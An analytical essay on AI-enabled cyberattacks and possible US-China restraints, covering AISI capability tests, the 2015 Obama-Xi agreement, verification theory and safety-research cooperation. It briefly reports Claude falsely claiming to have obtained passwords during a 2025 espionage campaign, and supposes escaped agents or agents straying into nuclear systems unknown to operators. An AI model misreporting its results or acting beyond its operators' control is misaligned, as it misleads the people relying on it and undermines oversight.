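AI models' ability to attack computer systems has improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that this task length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate that would multiply it nearly sixfold in a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would multiply it less than threefold in a year.

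Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimated that each of these tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to an AISI report quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

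In AISI's tests on simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial control network, which no model had beaten before. But both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with initial access. AISI says the results do not show how well models would do against defended systems. The trend for long tasks also rests on only six tasks, and AISI has barely tested most of them on people.

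The best-documented real case had more modest results. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, though outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. At those rates, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns if they did not have to check the model's work. The number would be lower in practice because Claude sometimes falsely reported obtaining passwords or secrets, which made checks necessary.

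By lowering the cost of attacks, AI can also turn a shared incentive into a mixed one. Suppose damaging a shared system would bring an attacker benefits of 5, cost 3 to carry out and cause 3 in harm to the attacker itself. The attacker would lose 1 overall, so neither government attacks. If AI reduces the cost to 1, the attacker would instead gain 1, making an attack worthwhile. If the victim would still lose 5, the two governments' incentives are now mixed, even though neither has become more hostile.

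Defenders get the same tools, and the US intelligence chief testified in March 2026 that she expects AI to make both sides faster (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). But a defender has to repair a flaw after finding it. A bank can often do this in days, while a water company with old equipment and few technical staff may take months. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the advantage to go to whichever country uses AI for defence sooner, according to Arab48.

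AI also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. When only a few governments could break into a power grid, the skill required was a clue. It becomes a weaker clue as models let criminals do the same, and an escaped agent might attack without anyone ordering it to. Investigators have also relied on traces of human habits, such as working hours and language settings, which an AI agent may not leave. Anthropic could study the 2025 campaign because the hackers used its service rather than an open-weight model on their own computers.

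Even before AI, it was often unclear who was responsible for a cyberattack. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes China's hackers as a mixture of soldiers, officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, with varying amounts of state direction. A government accused of an attack can blame contractors, volunteers or criminals, and sometimes it is right.

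### The Obama-Xi agreement of 2015

Obama and Xi avoided some of these difficulties by choosing a narrow target. In September 2015 they agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

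The agreement did not cover spying on governments and armed forces or preparing for sabotage, and it had no inspections or penalties. The two leaders did welcome a UN expert report that included a norm against deliberately damaging critical infrastructure, but a hacker can enter a power company's network and wait there without damaging anything.

The agreement was also lopsided. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing, while China gave up something valuable under pressure. Nine days before the announcement, Obama had called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, and the press was reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a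 threat can produce restraint than about whether two governments will each give up something they want.

At first the agreement seemed to work. FireEye reviewed 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In June 2016, American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to a Reuters report carried by Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

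But intrusions had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign state's personnel. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. FireEye attributes the decline to these reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and treats the agreement as one event among many. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment.

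The figures have other weaknesses. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly on its customers' networks, so its count would also fall if hackers became more careful. It also could not always tell commercial theft from military espionage, because some data, such as data on navigation technology, could serve either purpose. Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

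American officials later concluded that China was breaking its promise. The US Trade Representative reported in 2018 that commercial hacking was continuing. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors dated part of that campaign to 2014, before the agreement, so some of the theft may never have stopped.

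The record fits at least two explanations. China may have held back while it feared sanctions, then had less reason to after the two countries began a trade war in 2018. Or it may have reduced its hacking for domestic reasons and increased it again once the reorganisation was complete, in which case the agreement made little difference. FireEye's figures cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what China would have done without the agreement. The case shows that the two governments can agree on a precise prohibition while continuing to spy on each other, but not that they could keep a promise to refrain from sabotage, which would require both to give up a military option.

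### Leaving nuclear command alone

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, has made the fullest case for keeping cyber operations away from nuclear command systems. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he uses "entanglement" for the ways nuclear and conventional forces have become bound together. American early-warning satellites, for example, would detect a nuclear attack but can also help defend against conventional missiles. If China interfered with them to protect a conventional strike, Washington might think China was preparing to use nuclear weapons.

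In *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton adds three ways hacking could lead a government to wrongly believe that its nuclear forces were under attack. The government might mistake espionage for sabotage or blame its opponent for a third party's operation, or malware might spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one. AI could make each of these more likely. For instance, an AI agent told to explore a military network might enter a nuclear system without the agent's operators knowing.

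Under a ban, the United States would give up a possible way to disable Chinese missiles before launch, and China would give up a way to blind the satellites that would help American forces in a war over Taiwan. Both would also lose intelligence, because the ban would have to cover spying to remove the first of Acton's dangers. Because an attack could lead to nuclear war, each government has a reason to hold back even if its rival does not. That reason is weaker for a government that believes it could achieve what Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike".

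Cheating would be detected only if the victim's staff found the intruder, which can take years, as Volt Typhoon's five years in some American networks suggest. Discovering an intruder during a crisis would itself be dangerous, because the victim might fear that its weapons were about to stop working.

A more basic difficulty with a formal ban is that the two sides would need to know which systems it covered. If the agreement failed, a list of protected systems would serve as a list of targets. The ban would also protect any conventional forces that used the listed systems, so each side would be tempted to list too many. Jake Sullivan, writing for Asialink, recalls that the much simpler 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate.

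Acton considers both unilateral restraint and agreed norms feasible. Unilateral restraint looks like the easier first step. Each government could require senior officials to review any operation that might touch the other's nuclear systems, using its own intelligence about where those systems are. Officials would make some mistakes, but neither side would have to publish a list of its nuclear systems.

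### Sparing hospitals and finance

Hospitals have little military value and the laws of war already protect them, so either government would give up almost nothing by promising not to disable them. Malware can also spread across borders. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea, disrupted British hospitals and also hit Chinese universities and petrol stations. It used a flaw that the NSA had discovered and then lost control of.

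An attack on a hospital would be obvious within minutes, but the attacker's identity might not be. Criminals already attack hospitals for ransom, and a government could blame them for an attack it had carried out or ordered. Agreements between governments don't bind these criminals. A promise not to attack hospitals would therefore be stronger if it included a duty to help investigate, like the one in the 2015 US-China cyber agreement. A government that repeatedly refused to act against gangs on its territory would then be breaking its promise, whether or not it had ordered the attacks.

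Hospitals need electricity and water. If a government promises to spare a hospital but is still allowed to shut down the local grid, the promise protects patients only until the generators run out of fuel. Extending the promise to power and water would solve this, but both sides would have to give up the wartime option they most want to keep.

Countries avoid cyberattacks on each other's financial systems in large part because they would suffer losses themselves. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American officials had planned a cyberattack on Iraq's banks before the 2003 invasion but held back partly for fear of damaging banks elsewhere. China holds hundreds of billions of dollars in US government debt and sells goods worldwide, so a collapse of confidence in American banks would hurt it badly.

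Under a 2017 Carnegie Endowment proposal, states would promise not to corrupt the data of financial institutions but could still spy on those institutions. In August 2026, US authorities said that hackers using tools from a Chinese company had targeted the Federal Reserve and, unsuccessfully, a hospital, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. Beijing denied it. If the hackers only wanted information, they would not have broken the proposed promise. Banks would probably notice corrupted records when their accounts no longer matched, but might need weeks to rule out error or fraud.

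China could reasonably object that the bargain favours the United States, which can shut foreign banks out of the dollar system through sanctions and would keep that power under the agreement. China is also building its own international payment system to reduce this exposure. The more it succeeds, the less an attack on American finance would hurt China, and the less reason China would have to refrain from one. An agreement would therefore be easiest to reach while the two economies still depend on each other.

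### Human approval for destructive operations

Requiring a person to approve any operation meant to destroy or disable something would mainly reduce the risk of an unintended attack. This requirement is narrower than the understanding on major military operations that Bessent described in November 2026, and would apply in peacetime too.

A human check would usually delay an operation only slightly. Hackers may spend years gaining access to a power grid, so waiting an hour for a final decision makes little difference. The people behind the campaign that Anthropic uncovered still made the main decisions themselves. Speed matters more when a defender wants to disable the attacking computers, perhaps within seconds. The two governments could exempt actions within a country's own networks. But a counterattack on foreign computers needs a human check more than most operations do, because it may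 damage a hospital or company whose machines the attacker has taken over.

Neither government could tell from the outside whether the other was complying. Malicious software looks the same whether an officer or an AI agent released it, and a government could forge a record of approval. Sullivan makes the general point that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles. After an accident, a government could explain who had approved what, but its rival would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

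The rule could also be easy to satisfy without achieving much. An officer might approve a campaign against "enemy logistics" and leave an AI agent to choose hundreds of targets. Approval would mean more if it named the target and the intended effect, and expired after a fixed time. Even then, people could approve attacks with disastrous results. The United States and Britain say Russian military hackers deliberately released the NotPetya malware against Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and disrupted companies in Russia too.

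The United States and China each have their own reason to require human approval for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, since neither wants software to start a war. In 2012, Obama required presidential approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018, Trump replaced that directive with one that let him delegate more of these decisions to the military. The United States made these changes without consulting China, and could tighten its approval requirements the same way.

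## Why a shared interest may not produce an agreement

Washington can tighten its approval rules for cyberattacks without Beijing, but an agreement requires both governments. They may fail to reach one even if both would gain from it. They may describe the danger differently, be unable to check each other's conduct, fear giving away secrets, or disagree about whether they must trust each other before making a deal.

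### How each country describes the danger

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. The documents included government policies, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages and picked out 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public.

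They then rated the overlap on each topic as strong if nearly all the passages showed the same understanding in both countries, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

Overlap was strong on only two of the eight risks: unreliable AI systems and too little information for users about how AI systems work. It was moderate on five, including bias, weak cybersecurity and "dangerous capabilities", which covers help with weapons, hacking and escape from human control. It was weak on privacy. On governance, both countries strongly favoured consulting companies and academics, and using AI to improve safety. They agreed moderately on testing models, outside audits, registering models and labelling AI-made content, and only weakly on legal liability and on restricting data or computing power.

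The strongest agreement is therefore about product safety, where the two governments have the least reason to disagree. Even on chemical and biological weapons, where Siddiqui and colleagues found the two countries' views fairly close, their approaches differed. A Chinese state-linked research institute tested models for content about hazardous chemicals, which it classed as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. Biden, in an executive order, asked how much AI would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet.

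Because of this difference, two honest laboratories running a joint test could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If one laboratory tests for illegal content, a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents passes. If the other tests for capability, it would remove the refusals and measure how much the model could help an attacker.

The study also covers only what governments and companies say, not what they do. A developer can publish a testing policy and ignore it, or test for dangers it never mentions in public. The texts change quickly. A Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 version but not in a later draft. Trump has since rescinded the Biden order that supplied much of the American evidence.

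Some of the gap has closed since 2024. For example, TC260's September 2025 framework covers the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. Governments can also agree on a rule for different reasons. One could forbid a model from explaining how to make nerve agents because the content is illegal, and the other because it helps terrorists. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which capabilities to test, what level of each is unacceptable, and how to keep advanced models from non-state actors. They would leave commercial product safety to separate talks on technical standards. They also caution that talks may not be most valuable on the topics with the most common ground.

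### Inspection and espionage

Once two governments agree on what to forbid, each needs to know whether the other is complying. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the inspectors would also see other things the state wants to keep secret. According to the paper, this is the main reason rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though they could save a great deal of money by doing so.

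In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the first requirement is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

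Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which the monitoring state can use to reward compliance. G is what a successful cheater gains, and k is the cost of trying.

Let S = 10, λ = 0.2 and k = 1 as illustrative values. If the weapon is worth 30 to the cheater, monitors need at least a 37.5 percent chance of detecting the effort. If it is worth 50, they need at least 87.5 percent. If any inspection with more than a 60 percent chance of success would expose too many other secrets, the two states can ban the first weapon but not the second, even though the second would shift power more.

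The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected state could keep opening its facilities until inspectors were almost certain to catch cheating. This assumes that enough access will always expose cheating, which is reasonable for a missile factory but doubtful for software that engineers can copy or alter in minutes.

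Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In one of these, between the United States and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office that concealed his weapons programmes. But that office also protected him personally, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it suspended its programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide.

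Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a spy could easily see one being built. An agreement on armies or air forces would have required inspections, and they never made one. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually worked around the problem for medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the 1987 treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

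Even with a good technical solution, governments must still decide how much doubt they can tolerate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements rather than technical findings. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. An opponent of an AI agreement could likewise ask for a little more certainty each time negotiators came close to a deal.

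### Civilian technology with military uses

Some technologies make the problem worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to get closer when the uses look alike, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widely used.

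| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states can mostly check from outside |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: states can accept close inspection | Drones and cyber weapons: agreements almost always fail |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", and it also includes anti-satellite weapons. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on these weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but had trouble proving it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American systems.

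A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so its purpose is hard to judge from outside. But inspectors in such a plant learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or military bases. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections.

The approach deliberately leaves out politics, so it can identify which agreements are harder, but not which will fail. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, falls in the dead zone and still survives, though it has no effective verification system.

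### Inspecting a data centre

Daley applies both theories to a hypothetical US-China agreement under which each country would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Neither would have to slow down, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. This is much less demanding than a limit on development, so it may be easier to accept, unless one government thinks a surprise breakthrough would give it a lasting advantage.

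A large data centre is easy to find because it needs a lot of power and cooling. Its purpose is harder to see, since the same chips may serve a shopping website and an intelligence agency at different times. Inspectors might therefore ask how many chips it has, how they are connected and what they have been used for. The answers could show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and where secret work is done. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that inspectors could learn what security systems protect the building.

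AI's closest equivalent to the missile sensor would be a chip that produced a cryptographic record of how much computing it had done, without revealing what it had computed. Daley thinks this is worth developing but says nobody knows whether it would withstand a hostile government. A rival could also keep such records, analyse them years later with better AI, and perhaps learn how reliable the other country's chips were from a pattern of breakdowns.

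*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because the same information can bring a military advantage. Daley describes a possible vicious circle. A government that fears espionage hands over less data, which makes its rival more suspicious. The rival then asks for more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

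The threshold would also go out of date. If developers learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous training run could fall below the limit. Inspectors might then correctly report full compliance even though the limit no longer provided any warning of dangerous runs.

### Checking a promise about nuclear decisions

Inspection would help even less with the 2024 statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. To check compliance, American inspectors would have to trace how a Chinese launch order would pass from the leadership to the missile crew and examine the software along the way. They would learn how to interrupt the order, which is among the most dangerous things a rival could know. The inspection still would not show that China was keeping the promise, because software that advises an officer can look much like software that replaces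 one, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left.

But the promise may not need checking. Coe and Vaynman's inequality holds even when τ is zero if the expected gain from cheating (λ × G) is smaller than its cost (k). A government that sees no advantage in letting a machine launch its missiles will keep people in charge whether or not anyone checks.

If fear of a disarming attack made automatic retaliation more tempting, inspection could not keep a promise to forgo it from failing. The best way to protect such a promise is to avoid creating the temptation, for instance by not threatening the other side's ability to retaliate.

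### Safety research that helps a rival

Governments may not avoid these difficulties by starting with joint research on safety, because a method that makes AI safer can also make it more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally, done largely for safety, has also sometimes led to more efficient designs.

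*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies four risks of working with a rival. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side (a concern about relative gains), or expose secrets about other technologies. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui, Yoshua Bengio and others, assesses four areas of research for these risks.

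Bucknall and colleagues consider two of the areas easier to share. The first is verification, which mostly confirms claims already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, so research on it is unlikely to make models more capable. The main dangers are that this research may reveal details of each country's chips and that a partner may build in a secret way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. The second area is agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, because setting these mostly means writing down what both sides already know.

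Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models are harder to agree on. Computing power set aside for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Testers who want to find the limits of a model's abilities look for ways to get better answers from it, and those methods may also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a simple way to raise test scores, and some developers have since built it into their products. A test of hacking ability may also reveal what a government knows about hacking. Tests for false or biased statements are much safer to share.

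Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid the two harder areas altogether. They compare risks but do not measure how much each kind of cooperation would achieve, so the safest research to share could be among the least useful. American and Chinese scientists also already work together a good deal. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

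RAND instead considers engagement on non-technical subjects, such as risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting, safer than cooperation on technical ones. The United States might even learn more than it reveals, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' delay could matter.

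The two approaches lead to the same conclusion about incident reporting but to different conclusions about verification, which is highly technical. The four tests are more useful here than RAND's broader distinction because they are based on what a rival could do with the results. A method for proving how long a chip has been running may involve difficult mathematics and still do nothing to improve a model. A non-technical lesson about managing risk could help a rival put AI into weapons sooner.

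### Sharing nuclear locks in the Cold War

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains that both countries clearly benefited and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves. The United States gained from Soviet locks because they made it harder for a Soviet officer acting alone to start a war.

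RAND reports that the United States did not manage the same cooperation with China or Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. American experts had already been in contact with Soviet experts but had little contact with Chinese or Pakistani ones. American officials also worried that Pakistan, once it had better locks, would feel safe keeping its weapons closer to readiness, which could have made war more likely even though each weapon was safer.

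The history only partly supports sharing safety ideas between enemies, because many AI safety methods also make a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The closest modern equivalents of the lock are probably secure storage for model weights or a reliable way to shut down an agent. Even these could have the effect American officials feared in Pakistan, because an army that trusted its shutdown switch might give its AI agents more freedom.

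Contact between experts seems to be the more general lesson, and it can begin before there is a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used its ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI is changing too fast for a twenty-year programme, so he recommends short rounds of testing that could begin separately in each country or through unofficial exchanges.

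### Trust before rules, or rules before trust

American and Chinese officials may also disagree about what such contacts are for. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that in Western security thinking, rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build trust, while in Chinese diplomacy, trust is more often a condition for cooperating at all. Formal cooperation on a sensitive technology can therefore seem more dangerous than useful when relations are bad.

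The two governments could deadlock even if both sincerely want an agreement. Washington might propose inspections to build trust, and Beijing might reply that relations have to improve before it can admit inspectors. Each may take the other's position for an excuse.

The contrast is real but not as sharp as it seems. Coe and Vaynman's model is a pure example of the view Xiao calls Western, because good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary in it. But the model also explains why a state might want trust first. If inspectors could learn how to defeat a state's forces, the state has to be fairly sure before letting them in that their government will not use the knowledge. Britain refused inspections in the 1930s for much the same reason, as did the United States at times during the Cold War. China's caution may come less from culture than from its smaller nuclear arsenal, which depends more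 on concealment.

Some Americans also put trust first, which is why Brookings would leave red lines for later. RAND's account of the nuclear locks suggests that relationships between experts came before cooperation.

Xiao thinks strategic trust over AI is unrealistic for now and that the two countries should instead aim for a shared understanding of particular risks. They could exchange information about system failures and keep communicating in a crisis without agreeing on values or merging any institutions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also asks that neither government announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, which would require little of either side and might keep the talks from failing before they began.

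### Geneva and the rival organisations

The United States and China can easily enter talks with different purposes, as they did at their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

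This may have happened because nobody had settled who should attend. That explanation is simpler than Xiao's contrast, in which the Americans are ready to work on rules and the Chinese want to discuss the relationship first. Brookings recommends that both countries send technical experts together with officials senior enough to make decisions. Xiao sees a similar problem inside each country, where companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI but governments have the authority to act in a crisis.

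*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the dialogue's results as modest, but counts the nuclear statement six months later as the dialogue's most significant advance. Even a poorly matched first meeting can keep a subject on the agenda until the leaders take it up. But according to Xiao, the two governments had still not held another official conversation on AI by the beginning of September 2026, although their leaders had agreed in May to restart the dialogue.

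The United States and China have each supported their own international organisations. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington saw it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on chip and AI supply chains. China does not belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with American participation. Camp and Bachman write that the two governments also disagree about how large a role the United Nations should have and which values AI rules should reflect.

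The two governments are competing for members, which gives them opposed incentives on a subject where they might otherwise agree. Washington could see a sensible testing standard from WAICO as a way to increase Chinese influence, and Beijing could be just as suspicious of a standard from an American-led group. The suspicion now extends to products. Xiao notes that a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model. Washington has restricted imports of some Chinese robots and power equipment on security grounds. Neither country is likely to install the other's monitoring software without examining it carefully.

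The two governments can still talk directly, and Brookings advises keeping these talks separate from the rival organisations. An American official does not need to recognise WAICO to warn a Chinese hospital about an escaped agent. Both countries also already belong to the International Organization for Standardization, and either can adopt its technical standards without joining the other's organisation.

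### How much checking different restraints need

The amount of verification a restraint needs depends mainly on how tempting it is to cheat and how easily the other side would notice.

| Verification needed | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches; sparing financial systems that both countries rely on; screening DNA orders, if the protection at home exceeds the cost | A government gains little by breaking the rule, even in secret |
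| Little | Not bombing data centres; keeping drone boats at a safe distance; not releasing the weights of models above an agreed danger level | The other side can see most violations |
| Much | Slowing AI development; limiting large training runs; keeping slow human checks on conventional weapons; staying out of nuclear command networks | Cheating is tempting and easy to hide |

The limit on open-weight models is in the middle row because a developer cannot release such a model secretly. Foreign experts can download it and test it without visiting a laboratory. The two governments might still disagree about whether the model was dangerous enough to break the rule, and China would still lose more than the United States under the limit. China is therefore reluctant to accept it mostly because of what it would lose, and better verification would not change that.

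A duty to report escaped AI agents falls between the last two rows. If an agent shut down a foreign hospital, the victims would notice but might not know whose agent it was. But if a developer caught the agent on its own network, the other government might never hear about it. The duty will be easier to keep if early reports bring technical help rather than blame.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the need for verification by limiting something more visible. The naval treaties between the world wars restricted battleships because they were hard to hide, and held down spending on them for over a decade, but the same governments kept building other weapons. Under a limit on large training runs, developers could similarly keep improving a model's answers by giving it more computing power when people use it.
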